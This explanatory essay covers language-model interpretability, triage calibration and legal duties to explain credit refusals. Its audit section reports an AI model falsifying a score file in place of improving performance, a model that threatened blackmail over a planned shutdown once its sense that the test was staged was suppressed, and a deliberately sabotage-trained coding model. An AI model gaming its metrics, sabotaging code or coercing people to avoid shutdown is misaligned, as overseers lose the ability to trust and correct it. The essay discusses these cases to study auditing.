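### What this means for an unchecked answer

The false attribution to Karpathy is ungrounded. The mechanism suggests that the model did not abstain because it recognized the name, without checking whether it had the fact. If drug names work the same way, the name of a very common drug could suppress "I don't know" when a pharmacist asks about a rare interaction that the model has no information about. The same model might decline a question about an obscure drug, which could give staff too much faith in its caution. A hospital can test this without access to the model's internals by asking about obscure details of familiar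 drugs.

The features also signal the model's confidence before it writes anything. A developer could have the model search or abstain when "known answer" activity is weak. In the Karpathy question, checking only whether the features were active would have suggested that the model had the answer, while the strength of the activity might have given a warning. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects deeper self-knowledge or only a guess, based on the name, about what the model is likely to know.

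This account of the mechanism is an interpretation, but researchers can test it more directly than they can test a model's stated reasons. If the model justified its answer by saying that Karpathy works on neural networks, that reason would be plausible but leave out the role of the familiar name. By changing the "known answer" features, researchers have shown that these features affect whether the model answers.

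### Internal signals against stated confidence

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the smallest Gemma 2 model directly whether it was sure it knew a given name. It favoured "yes" even for unknown names. Its internal features did distinguish known names from unknown ones, so in this case they were more informative than the model's own report.

Recognising a name is easier than predicting whether an answer will be wrong. To predict wrong answers, the researchers looked for features in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model just before it starts to answer. The best feature, which is also active on text about undisclosed or unknown facts, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. The researchers excluded questions the model declined to answer, which removed nearly all those about players. They did not compare this score with stated confidence percentages on the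 same questions.

The studies discussed earlier that made such comparisons found little advantage for internal signals. The probe that Damani and colleagues tested separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than stated percentages did, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested did slightly worse than asking the model whether its answer was true. Tan and colleagues found that internal activity can help detect errors that a model repeats every time, but these results don't show that it reliably predicts errors better than stated confidence when the questions change.

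Sparse features have not solved this problem. Ameisen and colleagues list poor performance on classification and steering among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, and Google DeepMind reported weak results for them on practical tasks in 2025. A clearly labeled feature is easier to understand than a probe, but not necessarily better at detection.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

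Ameisen and colleagues measured some of the gaps. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement model without corrections chose the same next word as the original only 50% of the time, though the test was harder than ordinary text because it left out words that the original had predicted with more than 80% confidence. With the corrections for a single prompt, the output matches exactly, but nobody can interpret the correction terms. In one representative graph from the smaller model, the score for how much of the path from prompt to output ran through features instead of corrections was 0.61.

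The method also does not explain attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens it draws on. The replacement model copies these choices from the original. When the researchers asked for the year the Second World War ended and offered three options, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap for medicine, where many tests of models use multiple-choice questions.

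A graph can also miss part of the familiar-name mechanism. It normally includes only active features, so the graph of a hallucination will not show the "can't answer" features that should have been active. The researchers found these features by comparing the Jordan and Batkin questions. An investigator with only the hallucinated answer would first have to think of a similar question that the model declines.

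Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for drawing the graphs on open models. Neuronpedia hosts a public interface for the software and has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which describes the software, reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

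### Words the model does not write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to write that word, either immediately or later. To do this, the researchers measure how a small change in activity at one layer affects the final layer, and average the effect over 1,000 prompts:

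J = average of (change in final-layer activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

The method multiplies the current activity by J and converts the result into word scores, which gives a ranked list of words. The average picks out activity that could lead to a word in many contexts, not just in the current prompt. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J.

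The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the list included "spider" when a Claude model worked out how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. Replacing the spider pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The lens covers only part of what a model does. The patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of internal activity, and each stands for a single token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. Anthropic says these patterns play no part in recalling simple facts. A model could therefore recall a wrong dose without any sign of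 the error in the lens's list of words.

### What an audit before release can certify

Developers can use internal analysis to audit a model before release. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". Anthropic takes this as a sign of intent, which is plausible, but "manipulation" is also an ordinary word for processing data. An auditor who compared the file before and after would have found the false values without the lens.

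A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows more clearly what internal analysis can add. The model, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never tried to blackmail him, but before it had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged. An auditor who read only the original replies would have been too confident about how the model would behave in a real office.

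An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important computations, and that a clean result should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. If an audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that a fault remains after a clean result is:

remaining risk = prior risk × miss rate ÷ (prior risk × miss rate + 1 − prior risk)

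Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault. If the audit would miss 70% of such faults, a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.2%. If it would miss 5%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. An auditor can certify a low risk only if someone has measured the miss rate.

One way to estimate it is to train models with known faults and see how many the audit finds. Anthropic tried the lens on a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary coding requests, the list included "secretly" and "fraud", while an unmodified model showed nothing similar. This is encouraging, but an audit would need many such trials, including some in which the auditors did not know what to look for. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones.

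An audit before release also does not certify any particular answer given afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues traced one medical answer about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right abdomen. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and the graph showed active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a bile-duct or gallbladder disorder.

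That is a useful explanation of one answer, but Lindsey and colleagues say it does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert. In another case, involving a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, they could not tell from the graph whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against another. Even when the method works, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. A hospital with access to a model's internals could reasonably spend that time investigating a serious error, but not checking every answer before a doctor acts on it.

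## From a probability to a decision: emergency triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A model that advises patients has to turn a probability, such as a 10% chance that someone is in danger, into advice to go to hospital or stay at home. The right advice also depends on how much worse it would be to tell someone in danger to stay at home than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily, and none of the four properties covers that judgement.

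In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises members of the public about their symptoms. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. Each had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department at once.

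### Separating knowledge from priorities

A model may miss an emergency because it fails to detect the danger, or because it detects the danger but sets too high a threshold for sending people to hospital. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reused the cases to distinguish these faults. It tested two models from each of three developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model ran at three reasoning settings, giving 18 configurations.

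For every case, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate conversation, they asked only whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no. They then repeated the second question with seven different weightings of the two possible errors. These ranged from a missed emergency being 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit to its being one hundredth as bad. By comparing a model's probabilities with its decisions, they inferred the weighting that best explained those decisions.

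Their main analysis used 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant the emergency department. On the 576 cases, every configuration ranked patients well, with an AUROC of at least 0.95. A second analysis used 1,248 cases and counted the uncertain cases as emergencies. Its AUROCs were lower but still good, between 0.86 and 0.94.

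The decisions differed much more than the rankings. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The other models in the main comparison, given no instruction about priorities, caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients unnecessarily. The inferred weightings moderately to strongly favoured safety, and they changed with the reasoning setting as well as the model. A hospital that switched to a faster setting could therefore change its triage policy without knowing it.

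Stating how much each kind of error mattered shifted the models' decisions, but by different amounts. GPT-5.4 followed the requested weighting closely at every reasoning setting. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so when they reasoned first, but their decisions hardly changed with little or no reasoning. The two Claude models' decisions shifted in the right direction but less than requested, especially at extreme weightings.

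Yamin and colleagues describe these instructions as ordinary language that a clinic might use, but the prompt they print is more technical. It sets the cost of a missed emergency at 10 and of an unnecessary visit at 1, and tells the model to minimise the expected cost. A nurse's instruction to "err on the side of caution" might work less well.

### How much of the failure was about priorities

When GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, was told to weigh a missed emergency five or ten times as heavily, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A change of priorities alone would not produce this result, because a more cautious system normally catches more emergencies by accepting more false alarms. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities should have allowed,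 even at the same rate of false alarms, and suggest that it may not have applied one consistent weighting. They could not test the service itself, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its instructions.

The 64 emergencies also cover only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Each condition has two descriptions, and each description has 16 versions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The larger set of cases is more varied and includes stroke, meningitis and severe allergic reactions.

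The format of the test had a large effect too. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the original 60 descriptions. On the four emergency descriptions, the models chose too low a level of urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the same facts were written the way a patient would write them and the models could answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer that same message with a single letter.

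In every free-text miss, the scorers placed the model's advice in the "24 to 48 hours" category. For ketoacidosis without test results, for example, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scorers, which were two of the six models, were told to judge the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, and they often marked this advice as too slow. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers found this advice appropriate and did not share the original study's view that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

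Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. But a yes-or-no test leaves out a third option, getting more information before deciding. About 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the model did not yet know. Real patients often leave things out, and *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, suggests that this is a serious problem. On that test, models given extra instructions were right 66.9% of the time when they had enough information and 33.5% when they did not.

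Ability still differs between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Grok 4.1 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 13.3% of responses, compared with 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5. It also gave overly urgent advice slightly more often, at 7.3% compared with 5.3%. If the two models had differed only in how they weighed these errors against each other, Grok should have given overly urgent advice less often.

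### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency. If the patient stays at home, the expected cost is p × the cost of a missed emergency. If the patient goes to hospital, it is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Going to hospital is the better choice when p is above the point where the two are equal:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed emergency)

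If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. For a patient with an 8% chance of an emergency, staying at home has an expected loss of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 and going to hospital has an expected loss of 0.92, so the patient should go. At 3%, the expected losses are 0.57 and 0.97, so the patient should stay at home.

Medicine used this reasoning long before language models. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. His choice implies he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses the 5% threshold, with its ratio of 19 to 1, as the lower end of a range for sending samples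 to an expert.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. Suppose 3,000 patients fall into three equal groups with different chances of an emergency. An overconfident model ranks the groups correctly but states probabilities that are too close to 0% or 100%. The last two columns give each group's total penalty, counting 1 for a false alarm and 19 for a missed emergency.

| True chance of an emergency | Chance stated by the model | Cost if all 1,000 stay at home | Cost if all 1,000 go to hospital |
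|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 380 | 980 |
| 10% | 2% | 1,900 | 900 |
| 60% | 90% | 11,400 | 400 |

A calibrated model would keep the first group at home and send the other two to hospital, at a total cost of 1,680. The overconfident model puts the middle group at 2%, which is below the 5% threshold, and keeps it at home too. The total rises to 2,680, and 100 more people with an emergency stay at home. Sending everyone to hospital would cost only 2,280, so the hospital would be better off without this model. Overstating the risk in the last group does no harm, because both 60% and 90% are far above the threshold.

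*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* describes a real prostate cancer model that underestimated risk, which made it less useful than giving a biopsy to every man at elevated risk.

Most of the models in the triage study were poorly calibrated, which also makes the inferred weightings harder to interpret. Suppose a model sends patients to emergency care whenever it puts the probability of an emergency at 5% or more. It appears to weigh a missed emergency 19 times as heavily as a false alarm. But if the patients it puts at 5% really have a 20% chance of an emergency, it makes the same decisions as a calibrated model that weighs a missed emergency only 4 times as heavily. A model can therefore look cautious by its own probabilities and still advise too many sick people to stay at home.

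### Applying the threshold outside the model

A hospital can compensate for miscalibration without correcting the probabilities. Yamin and colleagues propose that its clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and decide how heavily to weigh one type of error against the other. A program then finds the threshold on the model's probabilities that minimizes the weighted total of errors. For the overconfident model in the table, any threshold between 0.5% and 2% would restore the right decisions. The method depends on the model ranking patients well by risk and on a stable relationship between predicted and true risk, so the hospital would have to repeat the process when the model or the patients changed.

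The hospital could put the chosen priorities in the prompt or have ordinary software apply the threshold. Software seems safer, because models do not always act on their own probabilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and let them abstain without penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Yet the models still answered almost every question, even very hard ones.

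The researchers then used each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer or abstain. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the score of every model in their results. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from −0.80 to −0.12 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all the scores remained below the zero a model would get by abstaining every time, because a threshold can't fully correct for stated confidence that is much too high.

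These results look worse than those of the triage study, but the tasks differ. Both triage options are answers, whereas abstaining means giving no answer, and training may favour answering. Many of the models Wang and colleagues tested were also older or smaller.

A threshold is also useless if a model's stated confidence hardly varies. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, gave a confidence of 100 in 292 of 296 valid responses on one test.

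### From numbers to words

Patients usually receive advice in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested how nine language models put numerical risk estimates into words. Each model read sets of 100 estimates, such as "0.08, 0.06, 0.12", and chose two phrases to summarise each set. One phrase described how likely the event was, on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The other described how uncertain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The sets covered 100 combinations of likelihood and certainty and were presented as forecasts of events such as cancer, floods and winning a bet. The researchers repeated each request ten times at each of ten temperatures.

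The consistency score is the share of repeated answers that matched. The calibration score measures whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Consistency, likelihood | Calibration, likelihood | Calibration, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
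| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

GPT-5.4 also used the likelihood phrases much as experts do, with an average error of 8 percentage points. The other models, most of them small, had errors of 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate the risk. Giving the models the most likely value and a measure of certainty directly did not help, so the difficulty was in choosing the words, not in summarising the numbers.

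The low scores for uncertainty are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The calibration score falls when a model leaves phrases unused, so a model that used only three phrases, in perfect order, would get only 0.56. But even the least certain estimates in the test varied by only about 7 percentage points around their average, and a careful person might never call such an estimate "highly uncertain". When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

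Even used well, these phrases would not be enough for triage. On the scale used by the UN's climate panel, "very unlikely" covers probabilities from 0% to 10%. With a threshold of 5%, the phrase could describe a patient who should go to hospital or one who should stay at home. The patient needs a clear recommendation, and a clinician who wants to check it needs the probability.

### How people respond to confident advice

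*Relying on the Unreliable* examines how people respond to a model's expressions of confidence. The 2024 study used models from 2023, and on average 47% of the answers these models marked as confident were wrong. Its findings about people are more lasting. Twenty-five participants saw questions about little-known capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's reply, then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on replies such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on doubtful ones only about 10% of the time. They also relied on plain statements such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, so a model that leaves out its doubts has much the same effect as one that claims to be sure.

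In a second experiment, new groups saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. When the system sounded confident only when it was right, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group received five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Their success rate was 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the next 30, even though the system made no more such errors. A third group received five hesitant right answers instead and recovered fully, reaching 98%.

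A program trained on human preferences to score replies gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to those that expressed confidence and −1.86 to those that expressed doubt. Training a language model on such scores may teach it to hide its uncertainty.

The participants were playing a trivia game in which they lost one point for a wrong answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about medicine. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research on medical advice in which members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied even correct advice. Clinicians have more knowledge with which to check advice, but less time. A hospital should test how its own staff respond before it relies on them to catch errors.

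An explanation could make wrong advice more convincing. *Relying on the Unreliable* cites earlier studies in which people relied too much on AI explanations as well as AI predictions. In one of the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". A reader might trust its advice more because it had mentioned the warning sign.

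### All four properties with the wrong priorities

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of an emergency, and 100 of them do have one. It bases every claim on the patient's own account and gives the same advice on every run. It advises all 1,000 to stay at home, and explains truthfully that it sends people to hospital only when the chance is above 50%. The model is grounded, consistent, calibrated and open about its reasons. But 100 people who need emergency care don't get it, because the model uses a threshold that makes sense only if an unnecessary visit is as bad as a missed emergency.

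Yamin and colleagues point out that no single ratio is right everywhere, since a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones. They recommend that a system ask for the user's priorities or apply a stated default that favours safety. This leaves open who should decide when a patient and a hospital disagree, since much of the burden of a false alarm falls on the hospital, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed emergency.

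Asking a model what its priorities are is not a reliable way to find out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout how they weighed the possible errors in four diagnostic tasks. All three struggled to describe the weighting that best explained their decisions. A hospital should therefore infer a model's priorities from its decisions on test cases, and repeat this after every update.

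## When the law requires reasons: a refused loan

A bank can learn which factors a model weighs most heavily from thousands of its decisions, but an applicant who is refused a loan sees only the decision on her own application. European and American law entitles her to reasons for the refusal. The rules cover interpretability at some length but barely address groundedness, consistency or calibration. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should use uninterpretable models for such decisions.

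### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. It relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments. When CK asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score showing very good credit standing and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". An Austrian court later saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet had actually rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

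The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed this right, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already told CK enough. She went back to court, where an expert concluded that she needed the mathematical formula, the data that went into it and the value she received for each item. According to Richard de la Tour's advisory opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), the expert also wanted her to have at least 25 comparable profiles of other people to check the result.

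In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step meets this standard, and the company must meet it even if the calculation is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. A letter could say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. If her file had the wrong moving date, she would then know what to contest.

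The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. If the real profile differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the real profile.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. A judge may be able to confirm that an explanation is faithful, but the customer may have to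 rely on that finding without being able to check it.

### Specific reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, an American lender that refuses credit must give "specific" reasons and "indicate the principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Writing that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the lender's system actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see why a factor such as the age of a car matters.

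The commentary also describes how a lender can choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant scores 60 points and needs 90.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 10 | 25 | 28 |
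| Unpaid card balances | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 38 | 42 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on her address (15 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but on her card balances (25 points) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are true of the same simple formula, so knowing a model completely is not always enough to identify the main reason for a refusal. A lender should choose its method of comparison in advance and keep to it.

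In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules for many lenders, warned lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. JD Supra's *CFPB issues new circular on application of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* pointed out that the circular added no new information about what the act and the regulation require. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but the act and the regulation still require lenders to give reasons.

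On 17 April 2026 three federal bank regulators also replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty models, and rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It covers how banks develop, validate and monitor statistical models. It excludes AI agents and generative AI, including language models, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

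So a bank that scores applicants with a language model has a duty to give reasons but no guidance from this source on how to test the model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) makes a similar complaint. The agencies said in April they planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Four of its articles bear on a refused loan:

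- Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to make it transparent enough for a bank to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where applicable, how it can help explain its output.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. The person in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and stay alert to the temptation to rely on it too much.
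- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the system's lifetime.
- Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Only Article 86 gives the applicant a right she can exercise herself. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an argument that this right may have little practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one. But Article 86 is wider in one respect. The GDPR right concerns solely automated decisions, while Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so it can apply when a loan officer reads the output and then decides.

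It may also have a gap, because the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and takes the decision. In CK's case Dun & Bradstreet ran the system and the phone company took the decision, so it isn't obvious that either counts as the deployer. The GDPR deals with this problem through an earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), which treats producing a credit score as itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

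The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The postponement covers Articles 13, 14 and 15, but it is less clear whether it affects Article 86, the right to an explanation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as applying to the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right may therefore have applied since 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet.

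Applicants can use other rights in the meantime. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026, and its Article 18 lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and for a person to review it.

### When these rules reach a language model

Most lenders have long used statistical formulas to score applicants, and Dun & Bradstreet's check may not have involved a language model. Whether the same rules cover a language model depends mainly on what the lender uses it for.

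In an example from CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a recruiter who has Microsoft's Copilot translate or summarise CVs, but assesses the candidates herself, is using an ordinary assistant. If her company uses Copilot to build a tool that scores, ranks and shortlists candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system. By analogy, a bank that has a model translate a payslip probably takes on few duties under the AI Act, but if it has the same model rate loan applicants, it could take on a provider's duties under Articles 13 to 15, even though another company trained the model.

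A model that only summarizes the file falls somewhere in between. Suppose a loan officer reads only the model's summary of a 60-page file, and the summary ends with "high risk of default". She signs the refusal, but the summary may have determined the outcome in practice. The reasoning in *SCHUFA Holding* suggests that a court would look at how heavily she relied on that phrase. The American duty to give reasons applies however much she relied on it, because it covers every credit decision, whatever the technology.

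A language model also makes the reasons harder to establish. It has no table of points to show where the applicant fell furthest short, and the reasons it states may not be the ones that produced its decision. The lender can change one fact in the application, as the CJEU's suggestion implies, and run both versions many times. If the model approves an applicant on 2 of 20 runs at her real salary of €2,000 a month and on 18 of 20 at €2,300, her salary was a real reason for the refusal. If it approves her on 9 runs at €2,000 and 11 at €2,300, the refusal was largely due to chance, and a letter that blamed her salary would be misleading. A lender that uses a language model will therefore find it hard to meet a duty to give true reasons unless the model's decisions are consistent.

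### The four properties in the rules

The table sets out the wording in each rule that comes closest to one of the four properties.

| Rule | Closest wording | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Interpretability: "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Groundedness, consistency, calibration |
| Regulation B | Interpretability: "specific", "principal reason(s)" | Groundedness, consistency, calibration |
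| AI Act, Article 13 | Interpretability: enable deployers "to interpret a system's output" | Groundedness, consistency, calibration |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Interpretability: "correctly interpret" the output | Groundedness, consistency, calibration |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Consistency, in part: "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Groundedness, calibration, interpretability |
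| AI Act, Article 86 | Interpretability: "clear and meaningful explanations" | Groundedness, consistency, calibration |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Calibration, in part: "outcomes analyses" | Groundedness, consistency |

Article 15 of the AI Act concerns consistent performance, which a system can achieve without always giving the same applicant the same answer. For example, a system could be right about 90% of applicants every month, even if it would refuse some of them on Monday and accept them on Tuesday.

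An outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened later. It can reveal that borrowers given a 12% chance of default actually default 6% of the time, which matters to anyone refused because the bank's limit is 10%. It only partly meets a calibration requirement, because a bank could limit the analysis to whether the model ranks borrowers correctly. The guidance that recommends outcomes analysis is not binding and excludes language models.

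None of the rules requires groundedness. This mattered little when a formula took its inputs directly from a database, but a language model can write that an applicant missed two payments when her record shows none. The GDPR lets her check and correct data about herself, but she would probably do so only after the refusal, and only if she learned of the false statement. A judge can sanction a lawyer for inventing a case, but these rules do not require a lender's model to cite the record it relies on. Lenders should require such citations themselves, because a program can check a claim about missed payments against the payment record far more easily than anyone can check a legal argument.

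### Whether the model itself should be interpretable

These laws require reasons for a decision but do not prescribe a type of model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for a stricter rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She would ban "black boxes", models too complicated or secret for people to understand, from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

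One of her two main premises concerns explanations produced afterwards by a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, the lender could use it instead, and if it doesn't, some of the explanations are wrong. Suppose a lender sends 10,000 refusal letters and the simpler model agrees with 90% of the refusals. The other 1,000 letters contain reasons from a model that would have approved the loan.

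The other premise is that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy on data organised into meaningful categories, such as income and past defaults. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences. It predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use and whose formula is secret.

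Similar evidence exists for credit. In 2018 the scoring company FICO and several universities ran a competition to explain black-box predictions on a set of home loans. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that interpretable models differed in accuracy from the best black boxes by less than one percentage point. This result comes from one dataset, which the organisers had already reduced to a few meaningful factors, and even a small difference could matter to a lender with millions of customers. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on a lender who claims to need a black box for ordinary credit records.

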